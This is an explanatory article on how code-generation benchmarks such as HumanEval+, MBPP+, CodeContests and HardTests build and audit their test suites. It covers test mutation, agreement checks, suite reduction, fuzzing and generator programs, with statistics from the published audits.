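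Strong models still get very different scores on MBPP+, but the differences don't seem to reflect programming ability. GPT-5.1 has the same MBPP+ score as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a far smaller and older model, although it solved 87.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems and the small model solved 18.9%. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than both, and lower than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 79.1. Gemini 3 Pro's score was already low on the three original tests, so the added tests are not the main cause. The way the evaluators extracted the code from its answers may explain the low score. GPT-5.1 fell behind mostly on the added tests, some of which check behavior that the problem descriptions don't specify.

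The suites remain useful for small models. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (October 2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their scores ranged from 34.1 to 78.0 on HumanEval+ and from 46.0 to 71.2 on MBPP+. The same model scored highest on both benchmarks, and the same model scored lowest. The middle two models changed order between benchmarks, but their scores differed by only about a point or less on each.

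High scores may also be partly due to memorization, because both benchmarks have been public since 2021 and models may have trained on their tasks. The EvalPlus leaderboard makes model providers responsible for avoiding this.

The errors that strong models still make on HumanEval+ tend to be easy to catch. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) tested GPT-5.3-codex, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three Claude models on 24 of the tasks. Between 3% and 12% of their first attempts were wrong, mostly because of ordinary logic errors. For example, task 107 requires a program to count the even and odd palindromes from 1 to n. One faulty program used Python's range(1, n), which stops at n − 1, so it never checked n.

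### Why more tests catch more errors

The program for task 107 gives a wrong answer only if n is a palindrome. The task allows n from 1 to 1,000, and 108 of these values are palindromes, so the program fails on 10.8% of possible inputs. If a tester chose ten values of n at random, the chance that the program would pass all ten would be 0.892¹⁰, or about 32%. With 40 values, it would be about 1%.

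In general, if a wrong program fails on a share t of the inputs that a generator produces, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − t)ⁿ

The table shows this survival probability for errors of different rarity:

| Share of inputs that fail (t) | Survives 10 tests | Survives 100 tests | Survives 764 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
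| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.05% |
| 0.4% | 96% | 67% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

We can call a test suite reliable for an error if it catches that error at least 95% of the time. Ten tests are reliable only for errors that affect at least about a quarter of the inputs, while 764 tests are reliable for errors that affect at least about 0.4%. For a large suite of n tests, this minimum share is roughly 3/n. MBPP's three tests are reliable only for errors that affect at least 63% of the inputs, and MBPP+'s roughly 105 tests only for errors that affect at least about 3%.

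Hand-written tests can do better than this because people don't choose inputs at random. A person testing the palindrome program would probably try n = 1 or n = 3, and either exposes the error.

### How rare are the errors that slip through?

Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) provide some measured values of t in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*. They showed five language models a task, its reference solution and its original tests, and asked for a program mutant with a subtle bug that those tests would miss. They then ran the mutants on the EvalPlus suites. Among the program mutants that passed the original tests and failed at least one added test, the median mutant failed roughly 10% to 30% of the added tests, depending on the model.

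A bug that 10% of tests catch (t = 10%) has a 35% chance of surviving ten random tests and almost no chance of surviving 100, so most of the 764 tests are unnecessary for catching a typical bug of this kind. But the models wrote these bugs on purpose, and a smaller or larger share of inputs may trigger accidental ones. The median also leaves out every bug that no added test caught, and those probably include the bugs that the fewest inputs trigger.

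Kiele and colleagues therefore looked separately at the program mutants that passed all the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its best prompt, wrote 65 of these, each for a different task. One researcher read them all and judged that 49 contained a real bug that the EvalPlus suites had missed. Another 9 behaved correctly on all allowed inputs, and in 7 cases the task description was too unclear to decide. One of the 49 bugs was in HumanEval task 18, which asks how often one string occurs in another. The suite never tests an empty search string.

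Of the real bugs that got past the original tests, HumanEval+ caught 144 of 151 (95%) and MBPP+ caught 299 of 341 (88%). MBPP+ has fewer tests, which may be why it caught a smaller share, although the tasks differ too. The remaining bugs passed the added tests as well, so Gemini 3.1 Pro found a gap in 7 of the 164 HumanEval+ suites and 42 of the 378 MBPP+ suites with a single attempt at each. The true number of suites with gaps is probably higher.

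### Why the gain levels off

The survival formula assumes that tests are independent, but mutated inputs resemble each other. Most are only a few rounds of mutation from a seed, and a few seeds produce most of the pool. If one input fails to expose an error, similar inputs will probably miss it too.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, estimate the effect with a formula from survey statistics. If ρ is the average correlation between the tests' chances of catching an error, n tests are worth about as much as

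n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, 764 tests are worth about 89 independent tests, and with ρ = 0.05 only about 20. However many tests the generator adds, the result never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 100 in the first case and 20 in the second. An error that affects 5% of inputs would almost never survive 764 independent tests, but with ρ = 0.05 it would survive about 37% of the time.

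This is an approximation, because an average correlation does not fully determine the chance that every test misses an error. Nobody has published a value of ρ for HumanEval+, so the two values here are just examples.

Ma and colleagues also measured how the gain levels off. They created tests for 270 contest problems with several methods, including EvalPlus-style mutation, and ran them on wrong programs that people had submitted, about 41 per problem. Twenty mutated inputs caught 67.5% of the wrong programs, and 50 caught 71.1%. If the tests were independent and every wrong program had the same value of t, going from 20 to 50 tests would have raised the share caught to about 94%.

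Correlation between tests is one reason for the small gain, but the gain would also be small if some errors were much easier to trigger than others. Suppose two-thirds of the wrong programs fail on many inputs and the remaining third on almost none. Twenty tests would catch nearly all of the first group, and the next 30 would add little even if they were independent. The two explanations lead to different predictions for very large suites. Independent tests eventually catch every error with t above zero, whereas a generator that keeps producing similar inputs may never catch some of them. In either case, a new kind of input is likely to help more than another hundred of the old kind.

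### Choosing a smaller suite

Many of the 764 tests catch the same errors, so evaluators can discard most of them if they know which ones to keep. Liu and colleagues treat choosing these tests as a set-cover problem. They list requirements, such as "some test catches this program mutant". The reduced suite must meet every requirement that the full suite meets, with as few tests as possible.

Finding the smallest such suite can take far too long, so they use a greedy method. It repeatedly picks the test that meets the most requirements not yet met, and stops when none are left. Here is a small invented example with two branches in the reference solution, two program mutants and two wrong programs written by models:

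| Test | Branches it runs | Program mutants it catches | Wrong programs it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | P, Q | None |
| 2 | A | P | X |
| 3 | B | Q | Y |
| 4 | A, B | None | None |

The greedy method starts with test 1, which meets four of the six requirements. It then adds test 2 to catch program X and test 3 to catch program Y, and leaves out test 4. The resulting suite has three tests, but tests 2 and 3 alone would have met all six requirements. The greedy method usually gives a small suite, though not always the smallest.

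The choice of requirements matters more than this loss. If the evaluator required only that both branches run, test 4 would be enough, and both wrong programs would pass. If the requirements also included the program mutants, test 1 would be enough, and both wrong programs would still pass.

### What each requirement keeps

Liu and colleagues tried three kinds of requirement, separately and together:

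- **Branches covered.** A branch is one of the ways a program can continue at a decision point, such as an "if". The reduced suite must run every branch of the reference solution that the full suite runs.
- **Program mutants caught.** The reduced suite must catch every program mutant of the reference solution that the full suite catches.
- **Wrong model-written programs caught.** The reduced suite must catch every wrong program that the full suite catches in a collection written by language models.

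The third requirement would be unfair if the collection included programs from the model under test, because the researchers would have picked the tests using the same errors they wanted to find. They therefore built a separate suite for each model using only wrong programs from other models, as if the model were new and nobody had seen its errors yet.

GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original tests and 76.2% on the full suite. The closer its score on a reduced suite is to 76.2%, the more of the errors caught by the full suite that reduced suite still catches. With a single requirement for choosing tests, GPT-4 scored 86.0% for branches, 82.9% for program mutants and 78.7% for wrong programs. With all three requirements, it scored 78.0%.

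The next table converts these scores, and those of three other models, into the number of passing programs that each suite rejects. The last row gives the average size of the suites built for GPT-4, all of which include the original tests.

| Model | Full suite | Branches | Program mutants | Wrong programs | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| ChatGPT | 16 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
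| CodeGen-16B | 10 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| StarCoder | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Tests per task | 764.1 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 16.1 |

Sixteen tests per task catch nearly as many wrong programs as 764. An average of 9.6 of the 16 are original tests, so between six and seven well-chosen additions per task catch 17 of the 20 GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests but failed the full set.

Selecting tests by branch coverage keeps little of the added tests' ability to catch wrong programs. The original tests already run most branches of these short solutions, so fewer than two more tests per task cover the rest. Coverage is also measured only on the reference solution. A wrong program may lack a needed special case, and running every branch of the reference solution may not reveal the omission.

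Choosing tests that catch program mutants worked better for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but those tests still missed more than half of the wrong programs the full suite caught. The mutants' small bugs are apparently a poor substitute for the mistakes models make. Choosing tests that catch wrong programs from other models worked best by far, which suggests that different models tend to fail on the same inputs. For three of the four models, adding the other two requirements made no difference. Liu and colleagues keep them as a basic guarantee that does not depend on any particular collection of wrong programs.

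### HumanEval+ Mini

The reduced suite that meets all three requirements is available as HumanEval+ Mini. It has 47 times fewer tests than HumanEval+, but the EvalPlus documentation lists it as only "23+%" faster. By default, EvalPlus stops at a program's first failure, so many wrong programs never reach most of the tests in the full suite. The tests are also quick. Running 200 programs per task on the full suite can require up to 25 million test runs, and the documentation gives a time of 2 to 10 minutes with 64 parallel processes.

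For HumanEval, the reduced suite saves little time and may miss errors that newer models make, because its tests reflect errors that models made in 2023. It missed three wrong programs from GPT-4 and three from ChatGPT that the full suite caught. These were the strongest models that Liu and colleagues tried on reduced suites. It missed at most one from each of the weaker models, though these numbers are too small to establish a trend. A reduced suite is more attractive when each test takes seconds instead of a fraction of a millisecond.

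### A limit on the number of tests needed

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, use linear algebra to find how many tests a task can need at most. They make a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, and enter 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. This is their example:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
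| Program 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rank of the table is the size of the largest set of columns in which none can be calculated by adding and subtracting multiples of the others. Here it is 3, because column 3 is the sum of columns 1 and 2, so tests 1, 2 and 4 are enough to catch every program in the table. A set of columns chosen this way is enough for any such table, because every other column can be calculated from the chosen ones. If a program passes all the chosen tests, its row has zeros in those columns and therefore in every other column, so no test catches it.

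The rank is an upper limit on how many tests are needed, and fewer may be enough. In the example, tests 3 and 4 catch all four programs. Programs 1 and 2 get the same results on these two tests, but that doesn't matter for a benchmark that only accepts or rejects programs.

Luo and colleagues applied this to programming contest problems. They first removed problems whose rank was below 5 and programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, since almost any suite would catch those programs. Most of the remaining problems had a rank below 20, and some had a rank close to 30. The final dataset has 877 problems. For each problem, it keeps as many wrong programs as the problem's rank. This gives 9,347 programs in total, so the average rank is about 11.

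An evaluator can pick out the few useful tests only after generating many candidates and running them on a large collection of wrong programs, so the small number does not mean that a generator could stop after 11 or 20 inputs. The rank also covers only the errors in that collection, and a program that fails in a new way can raise it.

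## Mutated tests for programming-contest problems

EvalPlus checks mutated inputs against input contracts, many of which Liu and colleagues wrote by hand. In 2022, DeepMind had far more problems to cover when it built CodeContests, a dataset of 13,610 programming-contest problems for training and testing its AlphaCode system. It mutated the contests' own tests and checked each mutated input by running 30 programs already known to be correct, rather than by writing contracts. It kept the input if all 30 programs gave the same output. The new tests caught many more wrong programs, but later audits showed that they also rejected many correct ones.

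### How DeepMind made the tests

Contest sites judge submitted programs on hidden tests. Most sites never publish these tests, but Codeforces shows them after a contest. The GitHub page for DeepMind's dataset, *code contests*, lists Codeforces and HackerEarth among its sources, and the dataset includes both correct and incorrect submissions. All the problems that DeepMind set aside for validation and testing came from Codeforces. Codeforces cuts off tests longer than about 400 characters, so the seeds (the existing tests used for mutation) were mostly short. The validation problems had about 14 seeds each.

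*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* lists the possible mutations: flipping bits in binary inputs, raising or lowering whole numbers at random, and swapping or changing characters in strings. The last two can apply to Backspace, one of the paper's example problems, whose input gives the number of cases and then two strings for each case. The program must print whether typing the first string, with some letters replaced by presses of the backspace key, can produce the second. The example test is the number 4 followed by four pairs of strings.

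| Mutation | Is the new input valid? | What correct programs would do |
|---|---|---|
| Change one letter to another | Yes | Print the same four answers |
| Lower the 4 to 3 | No, one pair is left over | Print three answers and ignore the rest |
| Raise the 4 to 5 | No, one pair is missing | Crash or print a fifth answer, depending on the program |

The agreement check would keep the first two inputs and discard the third. For each input it keeps, the output the 30 programs agree on becomes the expected output.

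DeepMind stopped after 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. If each program takes a tenth of a second, checking one input takes 3 seconds, so 10 hours is enough for 12,000 inputs. At that rate, a problem that fell short of 200 tests would have had more than 98% of its mutated inputs rejected. 6.3% of problems fell short, which DeepMind attributes to complex input formats. The 6.3% figure seems to cover only the validation and test problems, which average about 190 mutated tests each, compared with 79 for the training problems.

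The paper does not say whether mutated inputs went back into the pool to be mutated again. If they did, the average mutated input for a validation problem was about 2.6 rounds of mutation away from a contest test, by the same calculation as for EvalPlus. If not, every mutated input was one round away.

### Fifty programs checked by hand

To estimate how many wrong programs the tests accepted, DeepMind repeated its HumanEval check, reading one accepted program from a small model for each of 50 validation problems. This time the model had up to a million attempts at each problem. The share of accepted programs that were wrong was 62% with the original tests and 4% with the final dataset.

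Four percent of 50 is two programs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Even 14% would be a large improvement, but mutation may not account for all of it. DeepMind also removed validation and test problems that had fewer than five hidden or mutated tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output, since a program that always printed "YES" could otherwise pass. It did not measure the effects of mutation and filtering separately.

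The tests were much worse at catching slow programs than wrong ones. Programs that were wrong or too slow made up 88% of those accepted by the original tests and 46% of those accepted by the final dataset's tests. Of the 50 programs in the final sample, 2 were wrong and 21 were correct but too slow. None of the listed mutations adds items to an input, so a short seed stays short, and many slow programs are noticeably slow only on long inputs.

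DeepMind's researchers checked only accepted programs, so they could not find correct ones that the tests had rejected. If a problem's tests rejected every program, the model could never "solve" it, so it could not be among the 50 problems in the check.

DeepMind knew that correct programs might fail because about a quarter of the validation problems allowed several right answers, but the tests accepted only the answer that most human solutions gave. The researchers tried accepting any answer that a human solution gave. This rejected fewer correct programs but let through many more wrong ones, so they kept the single answer and noted that AlphaCode's scores might be too low.

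### Correct programs that fail

In 2024, researchers studying the effect of giving a model thousands of attempts ran the tests on solutions that CodeContests lists as correct. Of the 122 test problems with solutions in Python 3, 35 had at least one listed solution that failed. The researchers traced the failures to tests that accepted only one of several right answers and to mutated inputs that broke the problem's rules, for example with a zero where the description specifies a positive number. To solve such a problem, a model has to write a correct program that also happens to match the expected output, so extra attempts raise its score partly through luck.

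A problem counted among the 35 if at least one solution failed, so this finding does not measure what share of correct programs failed.

ByteDance's researchers measured the invalid inputs directly for *CodeContests+* (2025), a new version of the dataset. They first removed unsuitable problems, such as those that need a picture, which left 11,690. A language model then wrote a validator for each one, a program that reads an input and reports any rule the input breaks, much like an input contract. Only 67.1% of 1.18 million tests passed their validators.

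The paper describes the 1.18 million tests as generated, but that is also the total for 11,690 problems averaging 101 tests each, so the count probably includes the original contest tests, about 17 per problem. If all the original tests were valid, only about 60% of the mutated tests were valid.

Some of the invalid tests were probably harmless. In the Backspace example, a strict validator would reject the input with a leftover pair of strings, but the extra pair would not affect correct programs. A validator can also reject an input over a single extra space.

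Validators can also miss violations. The paper prints a validator of about 200 lines for a map-coloring problem in which each country is a polygon and no two countries may overlap. It checks whether a corner of one country lies strictly inside another and whether any borders cross. An input that listed the same country twice would pass both checks, even though the two copies overlap. ByteDance's researchers ran each validator on the example inputs from the problem description, which can reveal a validator that is too strict, but they say they had no automatic way to find rules that a validator had overlooked.

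These errors do not seem to have changed the overall result. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested their validators on clearly invalid inputs, such as ones over the size limit, and on unusual valid ones, and repaired any validator that failed. They then found that 71.4% of the CodeContests tests for 2,000 problems were valid, which is close to ByteDance's figure.

### How 30 programs can agree on an invalid input

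Suppose a problem gives a list of distinct whole numbers and asks for the second largest. Mutation changes [3, 7, 8] to [3, 8, 8], which is invalid because 8 appears twice. A program that sorts the list and takes the second number from the end prints 8. A program that finds the largest number below the maximum prints 3. Both programs are correct for every valid input.

If 2% of correct programs work the second way, there is about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that 30 programs picked at random all print 8. If they do, DeepMind's check would keep the input with 8 as the expected output, and the test would reject that 2% of correct programs.

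Contest programs are especially likely to produce the same output for an invalid input. The contest site guarantees that every input follows the rules, so programmers have no reason to check. Most programs run their usual calculation anyway, and those that use the same standard method get the same result.

The next table gives the chance that an invalid input passes the check, depending on what share of the correct programs behave differently from the rest. It includes the two-program check that *Klear-CodeTest* uses for inputs from generator programs.

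| Correct programs that behave differently | 30 programs agree | 2 programs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 98% |
| 5% | 21% | 91% |
| 10% | 4% | 82% |
| 25% | Almost 0 | 63% |

Thirty programs are therefore good at filtering out inputs that would reject many correct programs, but poor at filtering out those that would reject only a few. These small errors add up because a program has to pass every test. About 33 of the 101 tests for an average problem are invalid. If each of these rejected a different random 2% of correct programs, only about half of correct programs would pass them all. The real effect would be smaller if the same unusual programs failed repeatedly, or if many of the invalid tests were harmless.

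The check can also discard useful inputs. If a problem has several right answers, 30 correct programs will often disagree on a valid input. The programs may also disagree because one listed as correct has a rare bug. If 2% of the listed programs fail on a difficult but valid input, there is a 45% chance that the 30 include at least one of them, in which case the check discards the test that would expose the bug.

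### An audit with 1.72 million submissions

ByteDance's researchers also tested how well both versions of the dataset separate correct programs from wrong ones. For each problem, they took up to 100 submissions the contest site had accepted and up to 100 it had rejected. They kept the 10,166 problems with at least ten of each, for a total of 1.72 million submissions. Checking these against both sets of tests took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

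On more than 4,000 problems, about 39% of those in the audit, the CodeContests tests accepted at most 10% of the correct programs and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones. On these problems, even a model that wrote correct programs would rarely pass.

*CodeContests+* names invalid inputs and missing checkers as the causes. A checker is a program that accepts any correct answer instead of a single expected one. The paper does not report how many of the 4,000 problems each cause explains. Missing checkers probably can't explain all of them, because only about a quarter of Codeforces problems have more than one correct answer.

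Invalid inputs of the kind described above would not easily explain the rest either. If each invalid input rejected a random 2% of correct programs, it would take about 114 of them to reject 90%, which is more tests than the average problem has. Perhaps the 30 programs were too similar, for example because many people had copied the same solution. That would make agreement much easier to reach than the table suggests. DeepMind does not say how it chose the programs.

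The new tests in CodeContests+ produced far fewer of these failures on the same problems and submissions. Faulty labels or an unsuitable compiler would have affected both versions, so most of the difference must come from the tests and the method of comparing outputs.

### What replaced the mutated tests

For CodeContests+, a language model reads each problem, looks for likely mistakes and special cases, and writes a generator program and about 20 commands to run it. Each command sets properties of the input, such as its size. The validator checks the generated inputs and sends any errors back to the model, which corrects the generator. If a problem has several right answers, the model also writes a checker program.

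Running every command once gives about 25 tests per problem, and running each five times with different random numbers gives about 98. The researchers counted the problems on which the tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. The 98-test version had almost twice as many such problems as CodeContests. The 25-test version had over 80% more than CodeContests, with a quarter as many tests.

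The improvement from training a model on the new tests was much smaller. ByteDance's researchers trained a model based on Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs and receives a reward of 1 if a program passes all the tests and −1 if it does not. They then measured the share of LiveCodeBench problems that it solved:

| Training data | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
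| CodeContests | 95.8% | 78.6% | 32.9% |
| CodeContests+ | 96.5% | 81.2% | 34.0% |

Even these gains may come partly from a better choice of problems, not only from better tests. The paper says in one place that both training runs used the same problems, but in another that the CodeContests+ run used only problems whose tests had done well in the audit.

The training method may help explain why thousands of broken problems did so little damage. It compares each program's reward with the average reward for several attempts at the same problem. If the tests reject every attempt, all the rewards are −1, so the problem wastes computing time but has no effect on what the model learns. Tests that reject some correct programs and accept others are more harmful.

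Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *CodeContests-O* with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It solved 27.1% of LiveCodeBench after training on CodeContests. After training on CodeContests+, it solved 26.5% when the training used 25 tests per problem and 29.6% when it used about 97, so the new tests helped only in the larger number.

### Later audits disagree

Three later audits ran both datasets on labeled submissions. *AutoCode* used 195,988 submissions, half of them correct, for 7,538 problems. Cai and colleagues used about 11 million submissions, and their figures are for the largest version of CodeContests+. Shi and colleagues used 2,000 problems, half with one right answer and half with several, after removing all invalid inputs and repairing the checkers.

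| Audit | CodeContests: correct programs rejected | CodeContests: wrong programs accepted | CodeContests+: correct programs rejected | CodeContests+: wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoCode* | 46.3% | 7.7% | 31.6% | 8.6% |
| Cai and colleagues | 14.8% | 18.5% | 16.2% | 10.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, one right answer | 1.0% | 23.7% | 4.0% | 14.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, several right answers | 15.3% | 22.3% | 3.4% | 16.0% |

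The first row is consistent with ByteDance's audit, but the second is not. If the tests for 39% of problems reject at least 90% of correct programs, the average rejection rate across all problems must be at least 35%, not 15%. Cai and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it also passed the public tests from the problem description. This excludes many programs that give a valid answer different from the expected one, which are the most likely to fail without a checker.

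The share of correct programs that CodeContests+ rejects also ranges from 3% to 32% across the audits, which suggests that it depends heavily on how the programs are run. Shi and colleagues used only C++ programs and copied the Codeforces compiler settings. A program that Codeforces accepted may fail under another compiler, which would make the test look faulty. The audits are therefore more useful for comparing the two datasets within a row than for estimating either one's error rate.

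### Mutated tests without the invalid inputs

The audit by Shi and colleagues comes closest to separating the effects of mutation from those of the agreement check. After Shi and colleagues removed the invalid inputs, CodeContests rejected only 1% of correct programs on problems with one right answer. Mutation therefore produced plenty of sound tests, but DeepMind's check failed to filter out the bad ones. On problems with several right answers, CodeContests rejected 15% of correct programs even with repaired checkers, and the audit does not explain why.

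The remaining tests accepted 22% to 24% of wrong programs, compared with 14% to 16% for CodeContests+. In the *AutoCode* audit, which kept the invalid inputs, CodeContests had appeared slightly better than CodeContests+ at catching wrong programs. An invalid input can make a wrong program fail for reasons unrelated to its bug, so removing such inputs can make a suite look weaker. Shi and colleagues call this a masking effect. Removing invalid inputs from CodeContests+ made very little difference, but that dataset had hardly any.

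The mutated tests catch errors that the contest examples miss. In *Klear-CodeTest*, the public tests caught 47% of the wrong programs written by three language models, and DeepMind's generated tests caught 84%. The second figure is probably too high, because the researchers labeled a program wrong if it failed any test in a collection that included the mutated ones. A correct program that failed an invalid test was therefore counted as a wrong program caught.

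The valid mutated tests may have performed worse than CodeContests+ for several reasons. Small changes rarely produce the special structures that a generator can build on purpose. DeepMind's seeds were also short, so even better mutations would have had trouble producing the large inputs that expose slow programs. The agreement check may also have discarded some of the most revealing inputs, because programs with rare bugs disagree with correct ones on those inputs. A fair test of mutation would mutate full-length contest tests, check them with a validator instead of agreement, and compare the result with the same number of tests from a generator.

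## Coverage feedback, generator programs and adversarial search

The EvalPlus loop picks a seed at random, changes it slightly and keeps the result if it is valid. Other methods replace different parts of this loop. Coverage feedback changes the rule for keeping inputs, which also limits the inputs the loop can pick next. A generator program builds each input from scratch, without seeds or mutation. Adversarial search looks for an input that makes one particular wrong program fail.

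### Keeping only inputs that reach new code

A coverage-guided fuzzer such as AFL adds an input to its pool only if the input reaches code that no earlier input reached. This keeps the pool small compared with that of EvalPlus, which adds up to 1,000 inputs. If the fuzzer counts branches, it can add at most eight inputs for a function with eight branches, because each must reach at least one new branch.

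The rule works well for finding crashes in one large program, because a faulty line can cause a crash only if some input reaches it. The fuzzer also runs the faulty program itself, so new coverage can lead it toward the fault.

A benchmark's makers can measure coverage only on the reference solution, and the wrong programs that models write later will contain different code. Selecting HumanEval+ tests by branch coverage of the reference solution kept few of the tests that caught GPT-4's errors. Coverage is also a poor measure of running time. *HARDTESTGEN* gives the example of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. The numbers 12 and 8 run every branch and finish in two steps, while 13 and 8 run the same branches but take five. Consecutive Fibonacci numbers such as 13 and 8 are the worst case, but they add no branch coverage after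 12 and 8, so a coverage-guided fuzzer may discard them.

The same paper compares HARDTESTGEN's tests with those of SymPrompt, which gives a language model the possible paths through a program and asks for inputs that follow them. The researchers ran both sets of tests on 163 programs by GPT-4o. The published percentages imply that 88 of these programs were wrong or too slow. Of those 88, 43 passed SymPrompt's tests and 3 passed HARDTESTGEN's. All 36 slow programs failed HARDTESTGEN's tests, but none timed out on SymPrompt's. Of the 75 correct programs, 7 failed HARDTESTGEN's tests and 4 failed SymPrompt's.

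A general-purpose fuzzer also has trouble producing valid inputs. On 53 other programs, tests from AFL++, a successor to AFL, accepted only 30% of the correct programs, while tests from HARDTESTGEN accepted 87%. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the many invalid inputs that AFL++ produced.

### Comparing two programs with DIFUZZI

Coverage feedback is more useful when both programs already exist. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) describes a tool that estimates how similarly a reference solution and another program behave. The tool uses ordinary fuzzers that change raw bytes, but a language model first writes a converter that turns any sequence of bytes into a valid input.

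One of their examples is binary search, which needs a sorted list of distinct numbers and a target to look for. A simple converter could read the bytes 3, 1, 3, 0, 0, 1 as follows:

- The first byte sets the length of the list, here 3.
- The next three bytes, each increased by 1, are the steps from one number to the next. Starting from 0, they give [2, 6, 7].
- An even fifth byte means that the target comes from the list, and the last byte gives its position, counting from 0. The target is therefore 6.

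If the fuzzer changes the third byte from 3 to 5, the list becomes [2, 8, 9] and the target becomes 8. This one change alters three numbers and keeps the list sorted. The EvalPlus rules would need several coordinated edits to do the same.

DIFUZZI checks the converter in three ways. The converter must compile and contain the required function. It must also produce an input from each of 100 random byte sequences without an error or timeout, and the reference solution must finish normally on all of those inputs. If a check fails, the model receives the errors and revises the converter. DIFUZZI stops if no version passes within three attempts.

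The fuzzer runs both programs on each input and uses the coverage of both to decide which byte sequences to change further. If only one program has a special case for an empty list, the fuzzer can still find it from that program's coverage. DIFUZZI stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds. The similarity score is the share of inputs on which the programs give the same output or both fail.

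Dristi and Dwyer took 50 tasks from each of five Python and Java benchmarks. They paired each reference solution with a mutant containing one edit and with a program written independently by a person or a model. For each of the 500 pairs, they defined true similarity as the share of benchmark tests on which both programs gave the same output. They asked three language models to judge the similarity without running the code.

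| Method | Rank correlation with benchmark tests | Differing program mutants detected | Differing independent programs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUZZI | 0.94 | 100% | 92% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.86 | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 100% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder-32B | 0.63 | 95% | 51% |

DIFUZZI also used Kimi K2.5 to write the converters, so the same model was more useful for preparing tests than for judging programs directly. But the benchmarks include HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, which themselves contain mutated tests, so much of the 0.94 correlation is agreement with those tests. Dristi and Dwyer do not report a run without coverage feedback, so the converters may account for most of DIFUZZI's performance.

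Only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made a reference solution fail. This is only limited evidence that the inputs were valid, because a reference solution can return a plausible answer for an invalid input. In the earlier task of averaging the k largest numbers, Program A returned 3.75 when k was too large, and DIFUZZI would count that input as valid.

DIFUZZI is a poor replacement for a fixed benchmark suite. Its inputs depend on the program under test, so two models' programs would be tested on different inputs. A HumanEval run with 200 samples per task produces 32,800 programs, and fuzzing each for 60 seconds would take about 547 hours of computing. The method is better suited to checking whether a rewritten program still behaves like the old one.

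### Building large inputs with generator programs

A language model can write a small test input directly, but *CodeContests+* notes that the model's context window prevents it from writing very large ones. Tests often need large inputs to reveal slow programs. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), Qwen3-32B's tests scored 52.2 on programs with wrong answers but only 21.2 on programs that exceeded the time limit. A generator program avoids the context limit because a few lines of code can produce a very large input.

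*HARDTESTGEN* combines directly written inputs with several kinds of generator program:

| Source of the inputs | Number | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes them directly | 10 | Quick checks with small inputs |
| A generator draws random values within the problem's limits | 20 | Large, ordinary inputs |
| One generator for each type of answer, such as "Yes" and "No" | 10 per type | Catching programs that always give the same answer |
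| One generator for each weakness the model can think of | 10 per weakness | Special cases and slow programs |

Problems with several types of answer use the third row instead of the second. A validator program, also written by the model, discards invalid inputs. Up to eight human solutions then supply the expected outputs, and two of them must agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

The last row matters for a contest problem about a line of up to 100,000 squares with different heights. The task is to find the most moves a player can make by starting on any square and moving right as long as the next square is not higher. A slow program by Qwen tried every starting square and counted the moves from each.

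If the heights are random, most walks end almost at once. The program makes about 1.7 comparisons per starting square on average, or 170,000 in total, and finishes quickly. This generator makes every walk continue to the end of the row:

```
n = 100000
print(n)
print(*range(n, 0, -1))
```

The program now makes about 5 billion comparisons and runs out of time. The generator has three lines, but its output is almost 600,000 characters long. Local mutation of a short seed would be extremely unlikely to produce it.

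The resulting dataset, HardTests, covers 26,600 problems with an average of 39 tests each. Generating them with GPT-4o cost $0.23 per problem, or about $6,100 in total. The method failed on about 18% of the problems the researchers tried, sometimes because all the available solutions were wrong or the model produced no valid input.

The researchers compared HardTests with mutated tests on programs written by three models and by people. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept.

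| Source of the programs | Precision, mutated tests | Precision, HardTests | Recall, mutated tests | Recall, HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.6% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61.8% | 81.5% | 89.6% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 93.2% | 89.0% | 96.5% |
| People | 77.9% | 79.1% | 86.3% | 93.0% |

The mutated tests for the model-written programs came partly from CodeContests and partly from the researchers' own version of DeepMind's method, because CodeContests has very few of the AtCoder problems they used.

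The generators greatly improve HardTests' precision. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, precision was 42.4% with only the directly written inputs. Adding random and answer-specific generators raised it to 64.7%, and adding generators aimed at weaknesses raised it to 79.2%. Recall fell by less than one percentage point.

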